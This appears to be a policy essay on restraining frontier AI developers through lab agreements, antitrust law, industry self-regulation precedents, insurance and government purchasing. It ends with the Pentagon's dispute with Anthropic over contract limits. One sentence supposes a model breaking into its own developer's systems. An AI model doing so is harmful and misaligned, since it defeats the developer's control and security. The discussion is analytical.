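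There is good evidence that capability would keep rising under a cap on perplexity. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, yet they scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability, and Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose about 52 percent as fast as it did among the best open-weight models overall, with a plausible range from 35 to 75 percent. If that holds for the closed American models, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov cautions that it may not hold, especially once companies have a cap to work around.

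Half speed would still be a large change, and Kaplan's objections are better read as reasons to add other measures than to drop this one. Publishing the figures is also a small act of cooperation. Pachocki conceded that publishing OpenAI's figures would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", and Anthropic responded by publishing its own 12 days later, although nobody could have forced it to.

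### When a bargain can hold

Game theorists have a simple test for whether rivals can keep such a bargain without an enforcer. It extends the testing game between two countries to many rounds, each of which might be one generation of models. Let R be what a laboratory gets each round when everyone cooperates, P what it gets when everyone races, and T what it gets by racing while the others hold back. Let w be the weight the laboratory puts on the next round compared with this one, so w = 0.9 means a gain next round counts for 90 percent of the same gain now.

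Suppose everyone cooperates until somebody cheats, and after that everyone races for good.

1. Cooperating for ever is worth R + wR + w²R + …, which adds up to R/(1−w).
2. Cheating now is worth T once and P in every later round, or T + wP/(1−w).
3. Cooperating is at least as good when R/(1−w) ≥ T + wP/(1−w), which simplifies to w ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

If the other labs take k rounds to notice, the cheating lab gets T in each of those rounds, and the condition becomes wᵏ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P). The minimum w is then the k-th root of that fraction.

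| T | R | P | Rounds before anyone notices | Smallest w at which cooperation holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 3 | −5 | 1 | 0.20 |

A bigger prize for cheating makes the bargain harder to keep, and the prizes in AI are very large. Basu cites press reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus describes a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and that OpenAI's latest fundraising valued it at about $1.4 trillion. A very large prize also lowers w, because a laboratory that expects the winner to pull away for good doesn't expect many more rounds. In the second row of the table, a company that discounts the future only for the chance that the game ends starts to cheat once it thinks each round has more than about an 11 percent chance of being the last.

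Slow detection does almost as much harm. In the third row the prize is modest, but four hidden rounds raise the threshold from 0.50 to 0.84. Laboratories can speed up detection, and this is the best argument for publishing loss curves and for using assessors who work inside more than one company. A perplexity cap leaves some progress undetected, because a laboratory can obey it in public while making hidden progress in reinforcement learning. The others might find out only when the next model appears.

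The last row gives some reason for optimism. If laboratories believe that a general race ends in disaster, P is far below zero and even an impatient company will cooperate. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Its managers may not act on that belief, however, and they would also need to think that their rivals share it.

The model's assumptions favour cooperation between the laboratories in several ways. Passing the threshold makes cooperation possible but not certain, because racing forever is also a stable outcome if everyone expects it. The punishment for cheating is a return to racing, which harms the public as well as the cheat. The agreement also does not cover developers that never joined it. Each month the American companies hold back, Chinese developers get closer, which reduces R for the companies that comply.

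### The antitrust suit

Economists use the same algebra to explain cartels. Companies that agree to produce less also have to watch one another and punish any that produce more. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade, including agreements to limit output. A pact between the main AI companies to improve their products more slowly looks a lot like one of these.

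Amodei asked the government to mediate between the laboratories, or at least to let them cooperate, with a narrow antitrust waiver if necessary. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, collected the early reactions. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, was "deeply suspicious" of companies that asked for both regulation and an exemption. Aidan Gomez, head of the smaller developer Cohere, called the plan "a cartel by another name". OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, doubted that the companies needed a waiver and pointed out that airlines are already allowed to share sensitive safety information.

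On 18 September, four consumers filed a class action, *Buist v. Anthropic*, in a federal court in northern California. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products, and they want an injunction and triple damages. The alleged victims are paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026).

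The Sherman Act complaint relies almost entirely on what executives said in public and contains no leaked emails or secret witnesses, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer and Altman's reply as the acceptance. Amodei had written that some conversations would need a waiver, which they present as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one, which they present as proof of intent. The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety worries are fake.

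A sincere safety motive is a poor defence under US antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, and argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already chosen competition and only Congress could make an exception.

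The plaintiffs also face difficulties. Executives' praise for each other's essays doesn't necessarily show that they made an agreement, and a judge will want facts that point to one rather than to similar opinions. Subscribers must also show that they lost something, which is harder because two of the defendants released new models soon after the call to slow down. A real and effective pact would give future plaintiffs a much stronger case.

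Support from federal officials doesn't remove the antitrust risk. The Justice Department can tell companies that it doesn't plan to sue them, but private plaintiffs may sue anyway. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had propped up petrol prices argued that they were protected because federal officials knew about it, and the Supreme Court disagreed. The signatories of the White House accord have reason to worry, because they also promised to meet regularly to work out standards. They can discuss audits fairly safely, but discussing when to train the next model is legally risky, even if Ferguson, now a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, attends.

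Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill in July 2026 to exempt some cooperation on safety threats. The suit has probably affected the form of the proposals. According to Kaplan's summary, Pachocki wants each laboratory to adopt common limits on its own. Separate decisions are easier to defend in court than a joint one, but a company that adopts a limit on its own has no assurance that others will keep it.

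### Reactor operators and chemical makers

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Within nine months the American companies that ran nuclear plants had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to police themselves, and every one of them joined. Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from the operators' fear that one more accident anywhere would close all their plants.

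INPO sends a team of experienced staff, many of them borrowed from other operators, to each plant roughly every two years. They watch the work for about two weeks and then grade the plant from 1 to 5. The grades are secret from the public, but insurers take them into account, and the operators' chief executives meet once a year and see who came top and bottom.

The embarrassment didn't always work. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, and its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did too little. In March 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company in a letter that its management was a disgrace to the industry, and the company's two top executives left within months. Rees's account suggests that each body needed the other, because INPO knew the plant better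 and the NRC had the power to close it.

Unplanned emergency shutdowns at American reactors fell from roughly seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. The NRC also tightened its rules in those years, so the decline wasn't all due to INPO. Both bodies missed the corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers in 2002 found that acid had eaten through the reactor lid down to a thin steel lining.

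When the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) was founded in 1979, most US nuclear operators had local monopolies and did not compete for customers. INPO survived after many states opened their electricity markets to competition in the 1990s, so the precedent is also relevant to companies that are rivals. Its methods also spread abroad without a treaty. In 1989, three years after Chernobyl, operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which organises similar inspections. Regulators did not back the association in every country, and its members included the Japanese company that ran the Fukushima plant.

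In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry association launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1988 and made it a condition of membership. Companies accepted codes of practice on matters such as pollution, transport and worker safety. They reported on their own progress, and in the early years the programme had no outside inspectors or explicit penalties.

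Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using the toxic emissions that American plants had to report to the government between 1987 and 1996. They compared members with chemical companies outside the programme and allowed for differences in size and type of production. Members improved no faster than non-members, and on some measures more slowly. Companies whose plants were dirtier than others in their sector were also more likely to join, which suggests that some joined more for the reputation than to be held to the programme's standards.

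Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran (2013) found that plants in the programme did have far fewer accidents than similar plants outside it. A company gains from preventing explosions even if nobody checks, because they wreck its equipment and kill its workers, whereas most of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people. The association later required members to get outside certification, which suggests that self-reporting had not been enough.

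AI developers resemble both the nuclear and the chemical industries. A model that breaks into its own developer's systems harms the developer, much as an explosion harms a plant's owner, so laboratories have good reasons to prevent it without any agreement. A model that helps a stranger attack a hospital mostly harms people outside the company. For that kind of harm, the White House accord is stronger than early Responsible Care because it requires an outside auditor. But INPO had behind it a regulator, the NRC, that could shut down a plant, and the accord gives nobody outside the company the power to stop a model. If an auditor reports in 2027 that a signatory's controls have failed, the company's own board committee is responsible for getting them fixed.

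## Insurers' requirements

An insurer can't stop a company from releasing a model, but it can refuse to pay for the damage the model causes, and in some industries that threat has made companies more careful. Insurers' terms can also apply across borders without any agreement between governments, because reinsurers, which insure insurers, carry much of the cost of very large losses. Many of the biggest reinsurers are in Munich, Zurich, London and Bermuda.

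### Price, conditions, exclusions and inspection

An insurer has four main ways to influence a customer. It can charge a careful customer a lower premium. It can make cover conditional on precautions, such as working sprinklers in a warehouse. It can exclude a type of loss, which leaves the customer to bear it. It can also send an inspector before it sells the policy and while the policy runs.

Insurance can also make people less careful, because somebody else pays for part of the damage. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to reduce risk outweigh this effect, known as moral hazard. Some insurers enforce safety codes and pay for research, while others underprice risk to win customers. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, though the company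 did not fund the research.

All four tools depend on liability law, because a company buys liability insurance only against claims a court might make it pay. Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), which comments on a California policy report, makes this point against the idea that insurance alone would make AI companies bear the costs they cause.

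Insurers also need to know how often accidents happen and what they cost. Car insurers have data on millions of crashes, but according to EconoFact, insurers have no reliable data on large AI losses. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists six criteria for an insurable risk, including that losses should be independent of one another. House fires in different cities are mostly unrelated, but a fault in one AI model could cause losses on the same day at a thousand companies that rely on it.

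### What a policy limit does to the incentive

Suppose a company has a 2 percent chance each year of an accident that costs $50 million, so its expected loss is $1 million a year. A safeguard that costs $0.3 million a year would halve the chance, cutting the expected loss to $0.5 million. If the insurer lowers the premium by the $0.5 million it saves, the company gains $0.2 million a year by buying the safeguard. If the insurer charges every customer the same premium, the company spends $0.3 million a year on the safeguard and gets no reduction in return.

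Now suppose the accident has a 0.1 percent chance each year and costs $10 billion, and that the policy pays no more than $500 million. The expected loss is $10 million a year. If the company could pay another $1 billion before going bankrupt, the loss divides like this:

| Who bears it | Share of a $10 billion accident | Expected cost each year |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer | $0.5 billion | $0.5 million |
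| Company | $1 billion | $1 million |
| Victims, or a government that helps them | $8.5 billion | $8.5 million |

A safeguard that halves the chance of this accident prevents $5 million of expected harm a year. It saves the insurer only $0.25 million, so even a perfectly informed insurer would not offer a discount larger than that. The company's own expected losses fall by another $0.5 million. If the safeguard costs $1 million, nobody buys it, even though it would prevent five times as much harm as it costs.

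OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest AI laboratories, could each probably raise $10 billion at their current valuations, so the threat of a lawsuit would give them a reason to be careful with or without insurance. But some accidents could ruin even these companies. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of a system that kills a million people. A company would pay nothing for harm beyond the value of its assets and any insurance it could plausibly hold, so the essay proposes punitive damages. Courts would have to award them after smaller accidents, while the company could still pay.

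Trout nonetheless thinks insurers could do the most good with catastrophes that hurt people other than a company's customers, because the market gives companies the least incentive to prevent those. The two views are compatible, because Trout doesn't expect ordinary policies to achieve this. Trout proposes that governments require a few major developers to insure against catastrophic risks, ideally through a specialised insurer that the developers own jointly. An insurer with a lot to lose and only a few customers would have good reason to watch each of them closely.

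### Boilers, wiring and reactors

In April 1865, boilers exploded on the Mississippi steamboat *Sultana*, killing more than a thousand people. The next year, engineers and businessmen started the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which examined boilers before insuring them and kept examining them afterwards. An explosion cost the company far more than an inspection, so it spent heavily on inspectors.

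Insured boilers probably became safer, but a comparison with uninsured ones would overstate the company's effect because it turned away the worst risks. It also couldn't reach owners who didn't buy its policies. In 1905 a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Massachusetts then wrote its own boiler rules, and a national engineering code followed in 1915. Many states made the code law and let insurers' inspectors do the required checks, which extended the method insurers had developed to owners without policies.

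Fire insurers had a similar problem with electric wiring. In 1894 they began paying an engineer, William Merrill, to test electrical products in Chicago, and his laboratory became Underwriters Laboratories. Insurers, shops and local building inspectors came to look for its mark. The laboratory now runs independently of the fire insurers, and its mark is still on American appliances. The constraint has lasted, though it helped that the tests dealt with common accidents and that manufacturers could usually pass them at modest cost.

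Insurers could not cover nuclear power in the same way. In 1957 a US government study estimated that a severe reactor accident might cause up to $7 billion in property damage. Private insurers together offered $60 million of cover per plant, and the companies expected to build the plants would not go ahead with so little. Congress passed the Price–Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government cover and capped total liability for an accident at $560 million. The government later replaced its share with a pool financed by the operators. Each site now carries $500 million of private insurance, and if damages exceeded that, every operator would have to contribute, up to a total of roughly $16 billion.

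The cap is a subsidy, and the differing estimates of its size show how hard it is to price a rare disaster. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated in 1990 that it was worth about $22 million a year for each reactor. In 1998 Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected the calculation and got $2.3 million.

Nuclear insurers have still influenced safety. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual owned by the power companies, insures damage to their plants. It requires members to belong to INPO, the industry's inspection body, and considers INPO's ratings when setting premiums. This works partly because the owners share the loss of a wrecked reactor and can estimate it. Congress had to take over the risk of harm to the surrounding population, which is much harder to price.

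### Cyber insurers and ransomware

Cyber insurance, which covers the costs of hacking and data theft, is the closest recent comparison for AI. For years insurers sold it without knowing much about the risk. Sasha Romanosky and colleagues, in *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* (2019), examined more than 200 policies filed with American state regulators. Some insurers charged a flat rate regardless of the customer's security, and several had based their prices on competitors' prices or on other kinds of insurance. Daniel Woods and Tyler Moore (2020) found that insurers offered security advice and help after an attack, but that market conditions limited what they could require of customers beforehand.

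Insurers demanded more of their customers after ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and ask for payment, caused heavy losses in 2020 and 2021. American cyber premiums more than doubled in the year to the end of 2021, according to the broker Marsh. Many insurers stopped covering companies that didn't use multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* partly credits nervous insurers with making the practice normal.

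Insurers probably deserve some of the credit for the spread of multi-factor authentication, though software companies and governments were also pushing for it, and most of the research describes what insurers asked for instead of comparing break-ins at insured companies with those at similar uninsured ones. Premiums fell again from 2023 as insurers competed for customers. Companies have kept multi-factor authentication since then because removing it once it is installed gains them little. They would be more likely to drop a safeguard that is expensive to run.

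### When insurers walk away

The wreck of the *Exxon Valdez* in 1989 led the United States to pass its own Oil Pollution Act in 1990, outside the international treaties on oil spills. Ships had to carry a certificate showing that somebody would pay for a spill, up to a limit. In July 1994 the US Coast Guard issued rules that made a ship's insurer a guarantor, as Marine Link's *OPA 90 Update* explained. Victims of a spill could then sue the insurer directly.

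Most of the world's shipowners insure one another against such claims through mutual associations called P&I ("protection and indemnity") clubs, many of which are run from London. The clubs refused to become guarantors. About two weeks before the first deadline, 28 December 1994, West of England's *OPA 90* (1994) told the club's members that its board still opposed direct claims. The Coast Guard expected no severe economic disruption, but the industry hotly contested that conclusion, according to Marine Link's *Tanker Escorts, COFRs Fill OPA 90 Agenda*.

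The Coast Guard was right. Six days before the deadline, The Royal Gazette's *Full steam ahead for Bermuda pair Shoreline and First Line* reported that only two companies could provide the guaranties, both new and both in Bermuda, but they were enough. Shoreline's Feldman and Fedel (2003) recalled that the expected "train wreck" never happened, and by the end of 1996 Shoreline alone had issued 1,928 guaranties, according to The Royal Gazette. In November 1996 another provider opened with help from the managers of three of the clubs, including the UK P&I Club's own managers, Thomas Miller, according to the club's *US Oil Pollution* (1998). The clubs held to their refusal but could not block the requirement, because shipowners needed to reach American ports and other companies were willing to sell them guaranties.

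A smaller market may have less power over insurers. Alaska Legislature records from the early 1990s include a complaint that domestic and foreign underwriters "steadfastly refuse" to write the direct-claims clause that state law required, which left small fuel distributors almost unable to comply.

In the aviation case, insurers withdrew and governments took on the risk. Airlines need insurance against war and terrorism, and their lenders and many airports insist on it. On 17 September 2001, six days after the September 11 attacks, insurers gave a week's notice that they were cancelling cover for harm to people on the ground. They soon offered it again, but for no more than $50 million per incident, far below what airlines needed. Without more cover, much of the world's fleet would have stopped flying. That week, Congress let the US government insure airlines, and European governments gave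 guarantees. The European guarantees ended in late 2002, but the American programme lasted until December 2014, long after private insurers had returned to the market.

Insurers therefore have the least power when a government strongly wants an activity to continue. If insurers refused to cover American AI companies that didn't slow down, Washington could insure the companies itself, as it did with airlines, or cap their liability, as it did for nuclear reactor operators. The administration already describes AI as a strategic industry, and it could use that to justify either step.

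### Generative AI leaves the standard policy

For most of the AI boom, business insurance policies didn't mention AI, and insurers paid for AI-related losses because the policies didn't exclude them. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares this "silent AI" with the cyber losses that ordinary policies covered by accident twenty years earlier. Insurers responded then by excluding cyber losses and selling separate cyber policies. With AI, insurers also worry that one fault can repeat many times. Lyons's example is a badly adjusted AI camera on a production line, which could pass thousands of defective products before anyone noticed.

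The main change came in January 2026, when Verisk introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Verisk is a data company whose Insurance Services Office writes the forms on which most American general liability policies are based. The exclusions let insurers "generally exclude this emerging exposure", as Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the company. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and advertising claims "arising out of" generative AI. Of the other two, one applies only to advertising claims and the other only to products.

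Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) defines generative AI broadly, as any "machine-based learning system or model" trained on data that can create content or responses. American courts also usually read the phrase "arising out of" broadly, so an insurer might refuse to pay when a competitor sues a company for defamation over an advertisement that an employee drafted with a chatbot, even if the employee then rewrote most of it.

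Insurers have adopted the AI exclusion forms, though it is unclear how widely. In July, an insurance lawyer told Insurance Journal that more companies were asking state regulators for permission to use them (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). By September, the forms were on thousands of policies, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026). Two days after that article, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers' policies still didn't mention AI. Both reports can be true because the United States has millions of business policies.

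These exclusions do little for safety, because they treat a company that tests its AI system carefully the same as one that doesn't test at all. They also mainly affect the companies that use AI, so any pressure on the laboratories comes indirectly, through customers who ask who will pay for losses. Marsh's CEO, John Doyle, warned in October that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). At CSIS, Allen (2026) proposes four government measures to build an AI insurance market that speeds adoption, in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Policymakers who accept that aim will want insurers to cover more, but may not want them to set stricter requirements for the companies they insure.

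### Insurance with an audit attached

Some companies sell insurance that does reward testing. AIUC started in July 2025 with its own standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, which addresses problems such as leaked data, harmful output and unreliable answers. A company has its agent audited against the standard and can then buy cover. Armilla, a Canadian firm, began selling policies through Lloyd's of London the same year. It assesses a model first, and the policy pays out if the model later performs much worse than it did in the assessment. Munich Re, the German reinsurer, has guaranteed the performance of AI systems since 2018.

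Anyone can read what Verisk's contract forms exclude, but the safety benefits of certified agents are still mostly a sales claim. AIUC and Armilla haven't sold cover long enough for their claims records to show whether systems that pass an audit cause fewer losses. A company that sells both audits and insurance also has mixed motives, since a strict audit loses customers right away and a lax one costs the company money only when claims arrive. If other insurers carry most of the risk, the company may lose little even then.

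*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani 2026) proposes that the frontier laboratories themselves own a mutual insurer, which would enforce standards, review members' accidents and pay for shared safety research. Each member would lose money if another had an accident, so each would want to prevent it. Dattani co-founded AIUC and so also has a commercial interest, but the nuclear operators' mutual is a precedent for the proposal.

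Antitrust law might be less of an obstacle to a mutual insurer than to a pact between laboratories, because a 1945 law partly exempts the insurance business from federal antitrust rules where states regulate it. That exemption would probably not protect an insurer that told its members when to train their next model. A mutual also would not cover every loss. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) estimates that private insurers could barely cover losses in the low tens of billions of dollars, and that anything much larger, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure, is almost uninsurable. It also predicts that insurers will struggle to cover criminal misuse, because the customer can't control the criminal.

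### Who might have to pay

American courts have started to apply product liability law to AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of a 14-year-old user go ahead. Anderson Kill, a law firm that represents policyholders, reports that the judge found it plausible that the chatbot was a product. Strict liability could then apply, meaning the maker of a defective product may have to pay even if it was careful. The judge also allowed claims against Google, a supplier to the company. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled on the question.

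The European Union dropped a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025. But from 9 December 2026, its member states must apply a revised law on defective products that covers software, including AI, and lets injured people claim compensation without proving negligence. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report on risks but does not cover liability for harm (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*).

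More liability would give insurers more to do, but consumers would pay for it. The legal scholar Mark Geistfeld argues, in an abstract on LexBlog, that broad strict liability would often insure people twice, because health insurance already covers many of their injuries, and that they would bear the cost through higher prices. His argument is good for ordinary accidents but weaker for a catastrophe, which few people have insured themselves against.

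### What the laboratories carry

The laboratories have much less insurance than they might need. Dey (2025), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. One source thought the figure was much lower, and everyone the newspaper spoke to agreed that the cover fell far short of possible claims. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, OpenAI's broker, said that insurers lacked "enough capacity" for companies that build models. If $300 million is right, OpenAI's insurers would bear at most 3 percent of a $10 billion accident.

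Anthropic's insurance didn't cover all of the $1.5 billion it agreed in 2025 to pay authors to settle a copyright case, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. The IPO filing, from October 2026, also disclosed uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without a limit. If insurance exclusions spread, more customers may ask laboratories for such promises, which would move the risk from insurers to the laboratories.

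In the same filing, Anthropic warns that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (quoted in Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds that the insurance industry may lack the money or expertise to cover such losses. Companies selling shares list every danger they can think of, because investors may sue over one they left out. The unpaid part of the settlement is stronger evidence than these warnings, although the settlement concerned copyright, not a safety failure.

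No insurer is publicly known to have made a frontier laboratory delay or change a model. The laboratories can raise so much money from investors that losing a $300 million policy would hardly stop them. According to Dey, OpenAI has also considered insuring itself through a captive, an insurance company that it would own. Trout would not let such captives count towards compulsory cover, because a captive can't credibly threaten to refuse to insure its owner.

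## Government purchasing rules

A laboratory that can do without insurance may still want to sell to governments. A purchasing condition is a requirement that a government attaches to its own contracts, for example that a product must pass a safety test before any agency pays for it. Unlike a regulation, it binds only sellers who want the contract, and a company that refuses the terms can still sell to other customers.

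### When a condition reaches other customers

Some purchasing conditions also change what private customers get, because it is cheaper for the manufacturer to make one version for everybody. Suppose it makes N units a year and the government buys a share g of them. Meeting the condition adds c to the cost of each unit, and running a separate version for the government costs F. Making one version adds cN to the manufacturer's costs, while making two adds cgN + F. The manufacturer therefore gives the feature to everyone when c(1−g)N is smaller than F.

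Here are three invented cases in which a company makes a million units and the government buys 5 percent of them.

| Condition | Cost per unit (c) | Cost of extending it to other customers | Cost of a separate version (F) | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap component | $2 | $1.9 million | $5 million | Everyone |
| Expensive component | $300 | $285 million | $5 million | The government |
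| Limit on use, written into the contract | $2 in lost sales | $1.9 million | $10,000 in legal fees | The government |

If private customers will pay for the feature, c falls and even an expensive component can spread.

Training a frontier model costs too much to repeat for each customer, so a purchasing condition on how a developer trains or tests the underlying model would affect every customer. But a developer can switch off filters, adjust a finished model, or write a different contract for a single customer, so conditions on these need not affect anyone else.

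### Airbags and sleeping computers

General Motors sold about 10,000 cars with airbags in the mid-1970s and then gave up on them. A decade later, American car makers were still fighting a federal rule on automatic crash protection. In the mid-1980s the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal agencies, ordered about 5,000 Ford Tempos with a driver's airbag. The order was only roughly one in 2,000 of the 11 million or so new cars Americans bought each year, but Ford still had to solve the production problems to fill it. Ford later offered the airbag to other buyers as an option.

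The government's order for 5,000 cars with airbags probably made airbags look practical sooner, but it's hard to believe that it would have led the industry to adopt them without regulation. In July 1984 the Transportation Department issued a rule that phased in automatic protection, either airbags or self-fastening belts, from the 1987 models onwards. Car makers were choosing how to meet that rule when Chrysler began fitting driver airbags as standard in 1988 and its rivals followed. A 1991 law then removed the choice by requiring airbags.

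In 1992 the Environmental Protection Agency started Energy Star, a voluntary label for computers that switched to a low-power mode when idle. In April 1993 President Clinton ordered federal agencies to buy only computers, monitors and printers that qualified, with limited exceptions. The government was one of the world's largest computer buyers, the feature cost little, and manufacturers did not want a separate production line for machines without it. Within a few years most new computers and monitors carried the label. Japan adopted it for office equipment in 1995.

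Several large manufacturers had signed up before the president's order, so some of the change would have happened anyway. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory also found that many offices had sleep mode switched off. The purchasing condition changed what manufacturers shipped more than how people used it. But it lasted, and in 2005 Congress wrote a similar requirement into law, so it no longer depended on a president's order.

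### Massachusetts and Burma

Both of those conditions concerned what the government was buying, but in 1996 Massachusetts tried to influence what its suppliers did elsewhere. It put companies that did business in Burma, then under military rule, on a restricted list. A listed company could generally win a state contract only if the next lowest bid was more than 10 percent higher.

The Massachusetts law had some effect. The National Foreign Trade Council, a business group that sued to overturn it, had 34 members on the state's list, and three of them left Burma after the law passed. But three months after Massachusetts acted, Congress imposed its own sanctions and let the president tighten or lift them. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down the state law because it undercut the president's power to bargain with Burma's rulers.

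US states can still set terms for their own projects. In 1986 the Supreme Court stopped Wisconsin from refusing to buy from companies that repeatedly broke federal labour law, but in 1993 it let a Massachusetts agency require a labour agreement for the clean-up of Boston Harbor. A state therefore has a stronger legal case for requiring safety tests of an AI system it is buying than for boycotting a laboratory because it released a dangerous model elsewhere.

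National governments face a similar limit. The European Union and Japan complained to the World Trade Organization that the Burma law broke its Agreement on Government Procurement, a treaty that the United States, the EU, Britain and Japan have joined and China has not. They suspended the case while American courts dealt with the law. For the contracts it covers, the agreement lets governments screen bidders only on their legal, financial and technical capacity. Product specifications must not create unnecessary obstacles to trade. The agreement makes exceptions for public safety and national security, so a relevant safety test would probably survive a challenge.

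### The Pentagon against Anthropic's limits

Washington had pushed car and computer makers to add something. In 2026 it used its purchasing power to take limits off AI.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the company signed a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. The military's version, Claude Gov, already had looser terms than the public one and allowed offensive cyber operations. The two remaining limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, were only contract terms. Anthropic couldn't enforce them by technical means or see how the military used the model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

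The dispute then escalated quickly:

1. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two limits.
2. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every Pentagon contract for AI.
3. On 24 February he gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. Otherwise he would label Anthropic a supply chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without limits.
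4. Amodei refused on the 26th. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company.
5. On 3 March Hegseth formally excluded Anthropic from Pentagon supply chains. On the 4th his under secretary, Emil Michael, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close here".
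6. On 9 March Anthropic sued in California and in Washington, because Hegseth had relied on two laws and Congress sends challenges under one of them straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

The Pentagon's main argument is about who controls military operations. Michael wrote that Anthropic could change Claude's behaviour in the middle of a war, and he pointed to an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a sensitive operation. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, makes the general case that a company may decline the government's business, but a supplier the military depends on shouldn't control which lawful operations go ahead.

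Amodei argued that Claude couldn't yet be trusted to choose targets without a person, and that the people who wrote surveillance law hadn't foreseen what AI can do with data about Americans. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Much of the disagreement is about how much protection the word "lawful" provides. Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, pointed out in a letter to Hegseth that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons, so a promise to stay within the law places very little limit on their use.

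### Two laws, two answers

Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the measures in March and ruled against the government on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the label in April and upheld it two to one on 25 September.

| | California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 provision for national security systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| The risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so that it fails to work |
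| Does motive matter? | Yes, and nothing showed that Anthropic was a saboteur | No |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for public criticism | The Pentagon excluded it for refusing a contract term |

Lin found that Anthropic couldn't access, alter or shut down a model once the military had installed it, and that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. She accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, but found that the 2010 law gave Hegseth no power to ban contractors from all dealings with Anthropic.

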